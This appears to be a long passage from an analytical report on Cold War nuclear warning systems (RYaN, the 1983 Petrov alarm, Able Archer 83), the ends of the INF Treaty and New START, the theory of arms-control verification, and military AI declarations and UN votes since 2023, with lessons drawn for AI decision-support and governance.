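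RYaN had two parts, a list of signs for spies to watch for and a computer model. In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London station a standing order to uncover NATO preparations for a nuclear attack, with instructions on how to report the signs. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, later published the order, as Unredacted (2014) recounts.

The signs fell into four groups, which Miles describes from East German records:

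- Political and military signs included unusually full car parks at the White House, officials abruptly leaving dinners, and extra maintenance on nuclear missiles.
- Intelligence signs included Western embassies destroying documents in bulk and tighter travel rules for Warsaw Pact diplomats.
- Civil defence signs included large blood drives, checks on fallout shelters and museums closing to evacuate their collections.
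- Economic signs included transfers of major assets to banks in neutral countries and the mass slaughter of livestock.

A KGB catalogue from 1984–85 lists 292 such indicators, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Miles dates the final version to 1986, so the KGB was still working on the list in 1983. Most of the indicators have innocent causes. A full car park may only mean a budget deadline, so an analyst has to know how often it fills up in an ordinary week to interpret it.

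The reporting rules made this harder. Gordievsky recalled that KGB stations had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. An officer could send in a rumour he thought was nonsense, and headquarters would add it to the rest. The reports were also not independent. If Moscow asks twenty stations to look for the same sign, twenty sightings reflect Moscow's request as well as what the Americans are doing. Anxious leaders then had reason to demand more reports, which could make them more anxious.

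The fullest public account of the computer model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in 2015. The Board drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It reports that the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. About 200 employees fed in new data, and the database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly chosen from the factors the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War.

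The model scored the Soviet Union's combined economic, military and political power against a United States score fixed at 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, though they preferred 70, and dangerously inferior at 40. By 1984 its score was 45. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership body, reportedly received monthly reports based on the model.

The score measured relative strength, not American preparations for war. KGB analysts treated it as a sign of the risk of war because they assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. Because the data included the Soviet labour pool and currency reserves, economic trouble in the Soviet Union could presumably move the score towards the danger threshold even if the US government had changed nothing.

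A partly censored passage in the review mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score dropping below 40, but the text identifying who made this claim is missing. The Advisory Board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans and could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo.

Miles doubts that RYaN was a working warning system in 1983. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that October that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The programme was housed in a KGB research institute, and the East German spymaster Markus Wolf thought it a waste of time. Miles's doubt is hard to reconcile with a model that began running in 1979. An older model of the balance of power may have been in use while the larger system, meant to combine that model with reports from spies, remained unfinished.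 If so, the model's score could have worried the leadership in 1983, but the computer could not have detected an attack in progress.

### The alarm of 26 September

The satellite warning system, called Oko, was separate from RYaN and about a year old. On 26 September 1983 it indicated a mass launch of missiles from the United States, which would have given Soviet leaders at most 25 minutes before the missiles arrived. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided at once that the alarm was false, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgement straight away.

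Miles disputes the popular account, in which one man saved the world from a frightened government. He argues that if Soviet commanders had been expecting a surprise attack, they would have challenged an officer who dismissed the first sign of one so quickly. This is a fair point, but the commanders may just have distrusted a new machine. Soviet officials knew that such systems made mistakes. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, noted in 1985 that American computers often reported flocks of geese or forest fires as Soviet attacks. The episode shows that the General Staff did not act on a single unconfirmed warning, but it is weaker evidence of what the generals thought of American intentions.

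Better contact with Washington during the alarm would have done little to help Petrov. A hotline message might have come too late, and an American denial would have been weak evidence, since a real attacker would also deny attacking. Dialogue could have helped only before the alarm, by making an attack seem less likely to the people who had to interpret it.

### Able Archer and the Soviet response

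Able Archer 83, which ran from 7 to 11 November, was the last part of Autumn Forge, a long series of NATO exercises. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) retells the fictional scenario, in which a conflict in Yemen drew in the superpowers and the Soviet Union went on to seize Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. NATO headquarters then practised the steps for releasing nuclear weapons. NATO held the exercise every year and announced it.

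Able Archer 83 differed from earlier exercises in at least four ways, according to the National Security Archive (2013). The staffs used new procedures for releasing weapons, and their messages moved imaginary forces through every stage of alert, whereas earlier scenarios had started at the highest stage. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that 170 flights had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence during Autumn Forge. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

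The National Security Archive points out that several of these features matched signs on the KGB's list. This was almost bound to happen, because the KGB had listed what preparations for nuclear war would look like, and NATO was rehearsing them. Nobody could tell a rehearsal from real preparations by counting signs. That required outside information, such as a report from a well-placed spy or an explanation from NATO that Moscow was willing to believe.

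The Advisory Board describes a larger Soviet response than earlier exercises had produced. The Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and commanders suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. On 8 or 9 November, KGB headquarters told its stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases.

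The air alert was a unilateral military step in the sense used here, though no available document links it to the computer. The Americans did not grasp the alert's full extent until two weeks after the exercise ended. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe, saw some of the signs at the time and advised against raising American readiness. The Board thought he was right but noted that he had acted on instinct. He had received no guidance on what the Soviet moves might mean. If American units had matched the alert, Soviet commanders would have had a second, more convincing reason to worry.

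### How frightened Moscow was

The Board concluded that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer", although it could not say how deeply. It believed at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO attack launched under cover of the exercise. The idea was familiar in Moscow because the Soviet Union had used exercises to hide troop movements before its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. A CIA (1997) study also judged that the wider war scare reflected genuine fears more than propaganda, but cautioned that the evidence on Able Archer itself came almost entirely from Gordievsky.

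Miles and the historian Mark Kramer reject the idea of a near miss. They rely on Soviet-bloc archives and interviews with former Soviet officials, and their evidence is strongest on the top leadership. Soviet military doctrine required the Politburo's involvement in any pre-emptive strike. The Politburo held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down in September, but Kramer found that its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member close to Andropov, said the exercise never came to his attention.

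Soviet-bloc intelligence also seems to have understood the exercise well. East German officers knew much of the script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Czechoslovak military's report afterwards covered Able Archer in little more than a page. Nobody has found the telegram in which, according to Gordievsky, Moscow warned its stations of a possible countdown to nuclear war. Kramer thinks Gordievsky probably misread rumours that KGB officers had passed on.

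Each side's evidence has gaps. The sceptics depend heavily on retired officials who had reasons to play down any panic, and most KGB files remain closed. The National Security Archive adds that Soviet analysts knew the exercise as Autumn Forge, so an official who did not recognise the name "Able Archer" might still have followed it. This objection is fairly weak, because East German military intelligence had used "Able Archer" in a report on the 1981 exercise. On the other side, the Board could describe in some detail what Soviet forces did but had to infer why.

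The dates of the alert matter more than historians' arguments about tone. Miles says it ended on 9 November, the day the scenario turned to nuclear weapons. Frightened commanders would hardly have relaxed then. But the Board reports that flights were suspended until the 10th and says only that the alert was evidently over by the 11th, the last day of the exercise. If the Board is right, the alert covered the most dangerous part of the exercise, and one of the sceptics' best arguments fails.

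The two sides also explain the alert differently. Miles sees it partly as a reminder to Washington that Soviet forces were ready, and notes that missile crews were told to expect a higher risk because of the Soviet national holiday on 7 November. The holiday may account for some of the activity, but the Board says that Soviet commanders ordered many of the steps in secret to hide them from American intelligence, and a hidden alert is a poor signal. The alert makes more sense as a precaution by officers who thought an attack unlikely but did not want their aircraft caught on the ground.

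Miles and Kramer are probably right that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack in November and never considered launching one, and the Board is probably right that parts of the Soviet military took the exercise more seriously than usual. These conclusions are closer to each other than the titles of the books and articles suggest. A text from the National Security Archive, republished by the History News Network, rejects the label "non crisis" but concedes that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch.

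In the formula from the first section, the loss from being struck first was very large. The Board cites American simulations in which, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the warheads their plans required. The harm from acting was enormous too. The Soviet General Staff had concluded in 1981 that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Even a badly frightened government would probably wait if acting could do that much harm. Soviet commanders took the much less harmful step of a secret alert.

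### What changed afterwards

A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. He had been talking to his secretary of state about a small group of experts who could help set up channels to Moscow. But in May 1984, American intelligence agencies told him that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. A month later, the CIA director sent him a list of unusual Soviet military preparations, which Reagan called "really scary". He later wrote that he wanted to meet the Soviets face to face to find out whether they were afraid, as the National Security Archive recounts.

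In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. These were permanently staffed offices with a direct link, used mainly to exchange notices that arms agreements required, starting with notices of ballistic missile launches. Either side could also send other messages through the centers as a gesture of goodwill. The hotline remained for the heads of government.

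The centres would have been of limited use in 1983. There was no launch to announce, because the missiles on Petrov's screen did not exist and Able Archer involved no launches. A goodwill message explaining the exercise's new procedures might have helped, though Soviet-bloc intelligence already knew much of its script. The centres were probably more valuable in ordinary weeks, when a steady flow of accurate notices gave each side a record to compare unusual events against.

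RYaN continued after the crisis, and better relations evidently did not lead the KGB to stop looking for signs of a surprise attack. The KGB was still compiling monthly reports on such signs in April 1989, and it closed the programme only in late 1991.

The programme's timing also fits poorly with a simple version of the claim. The Board dates the model to the mid-1970s, when relations were fairly good, and Soviet fear of surprise attack went back to the German invasion of 1941. Poor dialogue did not create that fear, but it probably made the search for signs of attack more urgent after 1981, and it left Soviet officers with fewer ways to check their assumptions about Reagan. The case therefore supports the limited inference that bad relations can shape what a warning system looks for and how its users read the results, but it does not show that they lead a state to attack.

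### RYaN and present decision-support systems

RYaN most resembles today's decision-support systems in how it turned many uncertain signs into a result that looked objective. The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The monthly score depended on assumptions its readers could not see, above all that American superiority would be dangerous. Modern software can hide assumptions in the same way.

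The Board's advice to American analysts would suit such software. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation of an opponent's behaviour, estimate how likely it was, and say what would happen if the government wrongly rejected it. In 1984 a reader might reasonably have thought Soviet fear was the least likely explanation and still seen that it was the most dangerous to dismiss. A single score of 45 leaves out both the alternative explanations and the consequences of a mistake.

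RYaN differed greatly from current military AI, however. People chose its indicators and, as far as anyone knows, its weights, so a KGB analyst could in principle work out why the score had fallen. The outputs of systems that learn their own patterns from data are often harder to explain. RYaN produced monthly reports on the balance of power between two countries, whereas many military AI tools suggest particular targets or courses of action, sometimes within minutes. Officials had time to ignore RYaN, and many thought little of it. They would probably doubt a faster and more accurate system less, which would make its rare errors harder to catch.

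## What states did when the INF Treaty and New START ended

In December 1987, three months after agreeing to set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It eliminated the American Pershing II missiles that had worried Soviet planners in 1983 and comparable Soviet missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Both treaties ended on known dates, so we can compare what the two governments did before and after.

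If weaker cooperation leads states to act alone, new weapons should appear after the treaties end and be hard to explain otherwise. The record only partly fits this prediction. Russia fielded a banned missile while the INF Treaty was still in force. The United States waited until it had left the treaty, then tested such a missile within 16 days, but took almost five years to send one overseas. New START's inspections stopped six years before its limits expired, and both governments apparently stayed at or near the limits until then.

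Neither treaty covered AI, and neither ended during a crisis, so the two cases bear mainly on what states build in peacetime.

### A banned missile and a planned withdrawal

The INF Treaty banned every ground-launched missile, nuclear or conventional, with a range of 500 to 5,500 km, but allowed similar missiles on ships and aircraft. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, while inspectors from each country visited the other's bases and watched the gates of a missile factory. The ban had no end date, but inspections ended in 2001 as scheduled. After that, each government relied on satellites and other intelligence to detect cheating.

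In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, which American officials later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described how he believed Russia had hidden the work. The treaty permitted long test flights from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher and under 500 km from a mobile one. Each kind of test looked legal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. American officials said Russia had begun to field it by early 2017. Russia said the missile's range was 480 km and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles.

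If the American account is right, Russia deployed the missile two years before the treaty ended, so the treaty's end cannot have caused the deployment. The missile helped to end the treaty, though American officials also wanted to respond to China, which had never joined and had built many missiles in the banned range. If inspections had continued for longer, they might have made the Russian programme riskier to start, but they would not necessarily have exposed the missile, because inspectors visited only sites that each government had declared.

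The United States also began preparing before it left the treaty. In late 2017 Congress approved $58 million for research on a ground-launched cruise missile, which the treaty allowed as long as there were no flight tests. President Trump gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and in March Pentagon officials told reporters they planned a test for August. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August. On 18 August the US military fired a version of the Tomahawk from an island off California, and it flew more than 500 km.

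A missile test takes longer than 16 days to prepare from scratch, so the programme began before the United States left the treaty. Leaving made the flight legal. The United States had funded research on such a missile for well over a year without flying one, which is the clearest sign in either case that a treaty restrained a government that wanted the weapon.

### From legal to deployed

The missiles that followed appeared slowly, and one planned deployment never happened.

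| Missile | Earlier work | First fielded or used | Time after the INF Treaty ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian 9M729 | Flight tests from the late 2000s | By early 2017, according to American officials | More than two years before |
| American ground-launched Tomahawk | Research money from late 2017 | Launcher sent to the Philippines, April 2024 | 4 years 8 months |
| Russian Oreshnik | Tests of a related missile, the RS-26, while the treaty was in force | Fired at Ukraine, November 2024 | 5 years 3 months |
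| American missiles for Germany | Announced July 2024 | Cancelled May 2026 | Never |

In 2019 President Vladimir Putin promised not to station missiles of this class in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO governments gave the promise little weight because they believed the 9M729 was already deployed. In October 2020 Putin offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia and suggested that each side inspect the other's disputed launchers. NATO did not take up the offer. In August 2025 Russia dropped its promise, and its Foreign Ministry blamed American deployments in Europe and Asia. By the end of the year Russia had put Oreshnik missiles on duty in Belarus.

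This sequence resembles the security dilemma, and the treaty, had it survived, would have banned the American deployments that Moscow cited. But Russia fired an Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro nine months before it gave up the promise, so the American deployments may have been a pretext for a decision Moscow had already made.

Russia notified the United States through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers about half an hour before the Oreshnik launch. The notice lowered the risk that American officers would mistake the missile for the start of a nuclear attack. Russia gave Ukraine no such warning, so the strike was unilateral towards Ukraine but much less so towards the United States. Crisis communication between Russia and the United States had continued even after the INF Treaty ended and their political relations broke down.

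The United States planned to send a battalion with Tomahawks, SM-6 missiles and a hypersonic weapon called Dark Eagle to Germany in 2026, while six European countries developed their own missiles. The deployment was cancelled for reasons unrelated to arms control. The Irish Times' *US move on long-range missiles creates problems for Europe* (2026) traces the cancellation to a quarrel between Trump and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, over the war in Iran.

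Germany then set out to acquire the missiles itself. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Германия берет дальнобойность в свои руки*, reports that Merz and Trump agreed in July on a German purchase of Tomahawks and launchers, for delivery by the end of the decade. It also describes a €12 billion German plan for weapons with a range of up to 2,000 km, which parliament still has to approve. The article adds that Russian missiles in Kaliningrad can already reach all of Germany, which would require a range well beyond 500 km. The end of the INF Treaty only removed a legal obstacle, while Germany's reasons for acquiring the weapons are the war in Ukraine, the missiles in Kaliningrad and doubts about American protection.

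### New START lost its inspectors first

New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The treaty did not cover short-range nuclear weapons or missile defences. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. On some visits, they picked a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their exact shape.

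The parties disagreed about the totals, even though these objects were easy to count. The United States met the launcher limit partly by converting 56 submarine missile tubes and 41 B-52 bombers so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), an explainer from a Russian state news outlet, says that Russia rejected these conversions and considered the United States to be 101 over the limit. Russia declared in 2018 that it had 1,444 warheads on 527 missiles and bombers, which was within the treaty's limits.

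Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. The United States and Russia kept exchanging figures on their nuclear forces until Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. He said Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine. He promised that Russia would still respect the treaty's limits. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates the end of inspections to 2023. The two dates are compatible, since inspections had already lapsed but Russia's suspension meant it now refused to allow them.

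In September 2022, the last time both governments exchanged figures, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420. In a report to Congress covering 2024, the State Department judged that Russia had probably stayed close to the warhead limit and might have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. The two countries thus kept roughly to the limits for nearly six years without inspections.

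Neither side rushed to build, which counts against a simple version of the claim about verification. But there were other reasons for this, since Russia was spending heavily on its war and American replacements for old missiles were running late. Satellites could still count silos, submarines and bombers but not the warheads on each missile, so uncertainty about warhead numbers presumably grew every year.

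### What followed in 2026

On the day New START expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military talks, which had been suspended since 2021. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that negotiators meeting in the United Arab Emirates had also agreed that new arms control talks were needed soon. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), arms control specialists Lewis and Stein discuss a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

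Russia and the United States held no negotiations in those six months. Moscow had offered in 2025 to keep to the limits for another year, but Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). A source told the newspaper in August that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In late September the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

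On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, discussed nuclear arms at their first three-way summit, in Shenzhen. Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers, but that China still expects deep American and Russian cuts before it accepts limits. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit* reports that they set no deadline or format for it and did not commit to a treaty.

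Estimates of the arsenals differ in what they count. Fox News gives about 4,000 warheads for each country, with about 1,700 of them deployed. Kang's figure of more than 5,000 each includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. A country could have 1,700 deployed warheads by independent analysts' count and still have met New START's limit of 1,550, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, while the analysts count the bombs stored for it. The estimates are also too rough to show a small build-up.

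Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blames the lapse on American plans. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), he says Washington had declared that it was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", apparently meaning its ability to load stored warheads onto existing missiles. Gatilov has an interest in blaming the United States, but some evidence supports him. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to let American submarines carry more missiles, which would reverse some of the disputed conversions. It barred the Pentagon from committing the money before 1 March 2026, 24 days after the treaty was due to expire.

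As with the 2019 missile test, the United States made preparations while the legal limit was still in force and waited for it to end. These preparations alone probably did not end New START. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, given China's build-up and Russia's short-range weapons. Analysts expect China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. This is a preventive fear about a rival's future strength, and inspections in Russia would have done little to ease it.

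### Why inspections are hard to accept

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that fear of cheating only partly explains why states refuse to limit their weapons, although governments often give it as the reason. A state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. States seldom do this because inspectors who can find hidden missiles can also find air defences and empty ammunition depots. The information that proves compliance may also help the other side to attack or to build more effective weapons.

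Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. In simplified form, leaving out the discount on later payoffs, the first state keeps its promise if

S[λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k

where S is the benefit of the agreement that it would lose if exposed, λ is the chance that a round of secret work succeeds, τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded, G is the gain from having the new weapon, and k is the cost of the work. Success also exposes the cheating, because the model assumes that a newly armed state reveals its weapon to bargain with it.

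Suppose, for illustration, that S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If the weapon takes a long time to build and λ is 0.1, the state complies as long as the chance of detection is at least 22 per cent. If the work is twice as likely to succeed in each round, the chance of detection has to be at least 63 per cent. Spies and satellites alone might provide a 22 per cent chance, but 63 per cent may require inspectors.

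The second condition is that inspectors must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack or arm than to keep the agreement. Suppose that in this example the watching state reaches that point when its chance of detecting a violation is 50 per cent. The two states can then agree to limit the slow weapon but not the fast one, even though both would be better off with a ban on each. Coe and Vaynman find that the main results still hold in an extension of the model where both sides can arm.

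Their historical cases fit this pattern. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed, without inspections, to limit battleships, which took years to build in the open. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers. Inspections of German industry after 1918 had shown that such limits could be checked, but Britain refused to be inspected itself. Its navy minister feared that inspections would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and that France would then stop believing British promises to defend it. Iraq blocked inspectors in the 1990s although it had ended its weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein feared that visits to his palaces would help the United States overthrow him, and American officials took his obstruction as proof of guilt.

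The INF Treaty is the most useful case because the same two countries first failed to reach an agreement and then succeeded. In the 1980–83 talks, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. In the 1985–87 talks, they settled for continuous access to a single Soviet missile factory, where a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals had opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

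That last detail is also a problem for the theory. Officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always say that inspections would expose secrets, so their statements are weak evidence of how severe the danger was. The Soviet Union also had a new leader in the second round, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West, which may explain both the milder view of inspections and the treaty. Coe and Vaynman have good evidence that the trade-off mattered to negotiators, but it is harder to show that it decided the outcome.

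Their theory is about why states make agreements, but it also helps explain why the two treaties ended differently. They argue that missiles of the INF class needed inspections because small mobile launchers could evade satellites. After those inspections lapsed in 2001, compliance could be checked only through intelligence, and Russia cheated. New START mostly limited silos, submarines and bombers, which satellites could count, and both sides kept roughly to its limits for years after the inspectors left. Two treaties are too few to confirm this explanation, and Russia may have wanted the 9M729 more than it wanted extra long-range warheads.

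Putin's suspension of New START in 2023 shows the other half of the trade-off, that inspections can reveal information useful for an attack. Ukraine had attacked bases of Russia's long-range bombers, and Putin accused the West of helping. In peacetime, letting American inspectors learn the layout of such a base would have been a minor risk. By 2023, Russia could plausibly fear that Ukraine would use what they learned in its next attack, though the suspension was also a convenient way to punish Washington.

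### Would they have behaved the same without a treaty?

Governments join treaties by choice, so a state that obeys one may never have wanted the forbidden weapon. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reasons that if a treaty constrains states, a member would have complied less had it not signed, or a state outside would have complied more had it signed. Otherwise the treaty only screens, meaning that it selects states that would have complied anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to von Stein, argues that a treaty can do both, so evidence of screening does not prove that the treaty has no effect.

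The best-known attempt to handle the problem in arms control concerns the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members outside the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to compare members and non-members more fairly by matching countries that had a similar estimated likelihood of ratifying the treaty in a given year and were similar on other measures. Members had a 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 per cent for similar non-members.

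Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. A government that secretly wants a bomb has every reason to resemble one that does not, so the measure of its preferences is least reliable in the cases that matter most. CSIS notes that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. It calls the finding the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that anyone can settle the question. The NPT probably reduces proliferation, but the sixfold gap may overstate how much.

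This method does not work for the INF Treaty or New START, because each had too few members. Simply comparing the years before and after the United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019 would also mislead, because missiles that Congress had begun funding in 2017 would appear to result from the exit.

The pandemic provides a cleaner test because it stopped New START's inspections for a reason unrelated to the dispute between the United States and Russia. Both governments kept exchanging data and reporting totals within the limits for the next two years, which suggests that the loss of inspections alone made little difference over that period. The test is weaker after that because Russia's later refusal to let inspectors return was political. It also covers the loss of only one form of verification, since data exchanges continued until 2023.

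### What carries over to AI

In both cases, states began preparing before the legal limits ended, and they will probably do the same with military AI. AI systems could also, in principle, be delayed as Germany's weapons were, when a quarrel between two leaders stopped the arrival of a weapon that was legal, useful and promised. But software faces fewer such obstacles. A government can install it on drones it already owns without asking an ally for a base, so the gap between permission and deployment could be far shorter than five years.

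Six years of restraint without inspectors is a poor guide for AI because it depended on satellites being able to count the weapons. Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI, but they expect limits on cyber weapons to be harder to monitor than limits on warships. Military AI is also hard to tell from civilian software, and a government can copy or change it quickly. In their model, secret work on such a technology is unlikely to be detected and likely to succeed before anyone notices. The airliner factories of the 1930s are probably a closer precedent than nuclear missiles.

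Some inspection methods from these treaties also work less well for software. New START limited the number of warheads, so inspectors could count them under covers that hid their design. Inspectors would need to examine a targeting system's design, and seeing it could teach a rival how to fool the system. Governments could more easily count drones or launchers, but the totals would not show whether a person approves each attack. Anyone checking the US–China promise of human control would face this difficulty.

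The model assumes that a state gains by revealing a new weapon it has built in secret, such as a missile, because a rival that knows about it will concede more. That assumption may also fail for AI, since a system that finds submarines or breaks into networks may be most valuable while the rival does not know about it. Its owner would then have good reason to hide it until a crisis, and the rival would have no chance to object or respond beforehand.

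## Military AI declarations since 2023 and what their signatories deployed

Since 2023 governments have endorsed several documents on military AI. Unlike the nuclear treaties, these documents limit no weapon and allow no inspections, so they provide dialogue without verification or crisis communication. Support for some of them fell in 2025 and 2026, but Israel, the United States, Ukraine and apparently Russia were using AI to find or follow targets before support fell. This order of events is mostly evidence against the idea that weaker dialogue makes states readier to use AI alone, which implies that they should have held back while support was high. Whether a state was at war also predicts what it fielded much better than which documents it had endorsed.

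### Three summits and an American declaration

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea and Singapore hosted the second in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each summit produced a non-binding document that governments could endorse.

The 2023 Call to Action asked governments to draw up national rules for military AI and stressed that people remain responsible for its use. The 2024 Blueprint for Action was more specific and included a point about keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 Pathways to Action has 20 principles. Its endorsers affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training. They also favoured sharing information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security".

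Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that about sixty countries endorsed each of the first two documents. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit endorsed the third. The United States and China did not endorse it, and both sent much smaller delegations than in 2024.

The fall from 60 to 35 signatories probably exaggerates the change in opinion, because the 2026 document was more demanding. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. A government might therefore have signed in 2023 and declined in 2026 without changing its views. Delegates also said that tension between Washington and its European allies, which has little to do with AI, had made some countries wary of joint statements in general.

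Accounts differ on whether China endorsed the 2023 Call to Action. Reuters reported at the time that China had signed it, and the Dutch government listed China as an endorser. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*, a later Reuters report from A Coruña published in The Straits Times, says that the endorsers at both the 2023 and 2024 summits included the United States but not China. This seems to be right about 2024 and wrong about 2023. The report describes both summits as having produced a "blueprint", so it probably conflates them. China therefore stopped endorsing these declarations in 2024, more than a year before the United States did.

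The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the 2023 summit and revised it that November. States that join agree to test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the revision omitted this. More than fifty states had joined by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

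The Declaration's current status is unclear. The Trump administration does not appear to have renounced it, but Horowitz and Kahn refer to the capacity-building work "previously done" under it, which suggests the work has largely stopped.

A government could keep every promise in these declarations and still use AI in a crisis without telling its rival. The declarations include commitments to improve weapons reviews and operator training, which might prevent some accidents, but none to give notice or consult. Any effect they have on unilateral use would therefore have to be indirect.

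The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will not adopt any. If he meant the term strictly, non-binding declarations can do little, because in a single round each side does better by breaking the bargain whatever the other does. Restraint can be in each side's interest if the game repeats and each can see what the other did last time, but seeing that is difficult with military AI.

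### Votes at the United Nations

Every autumn, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which includes all member states, votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does. These resolutions are also non-binding, but the votes are on the record, and the wording changes less from year to year than the wording of the REAIM declarations did between summits.

| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
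|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons | Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Military AI in general | Committee, November 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Military AI in general | Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command | Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

Support for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons has changed little since 2023. The first won 152 votes that year, and the latest version won 163 in committee in October 2026, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty. But the United States changed its position on military AI resolutions. In 2024 it voted for one that only North Korea and Russia opposed, and a year later it voted against a similar text, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

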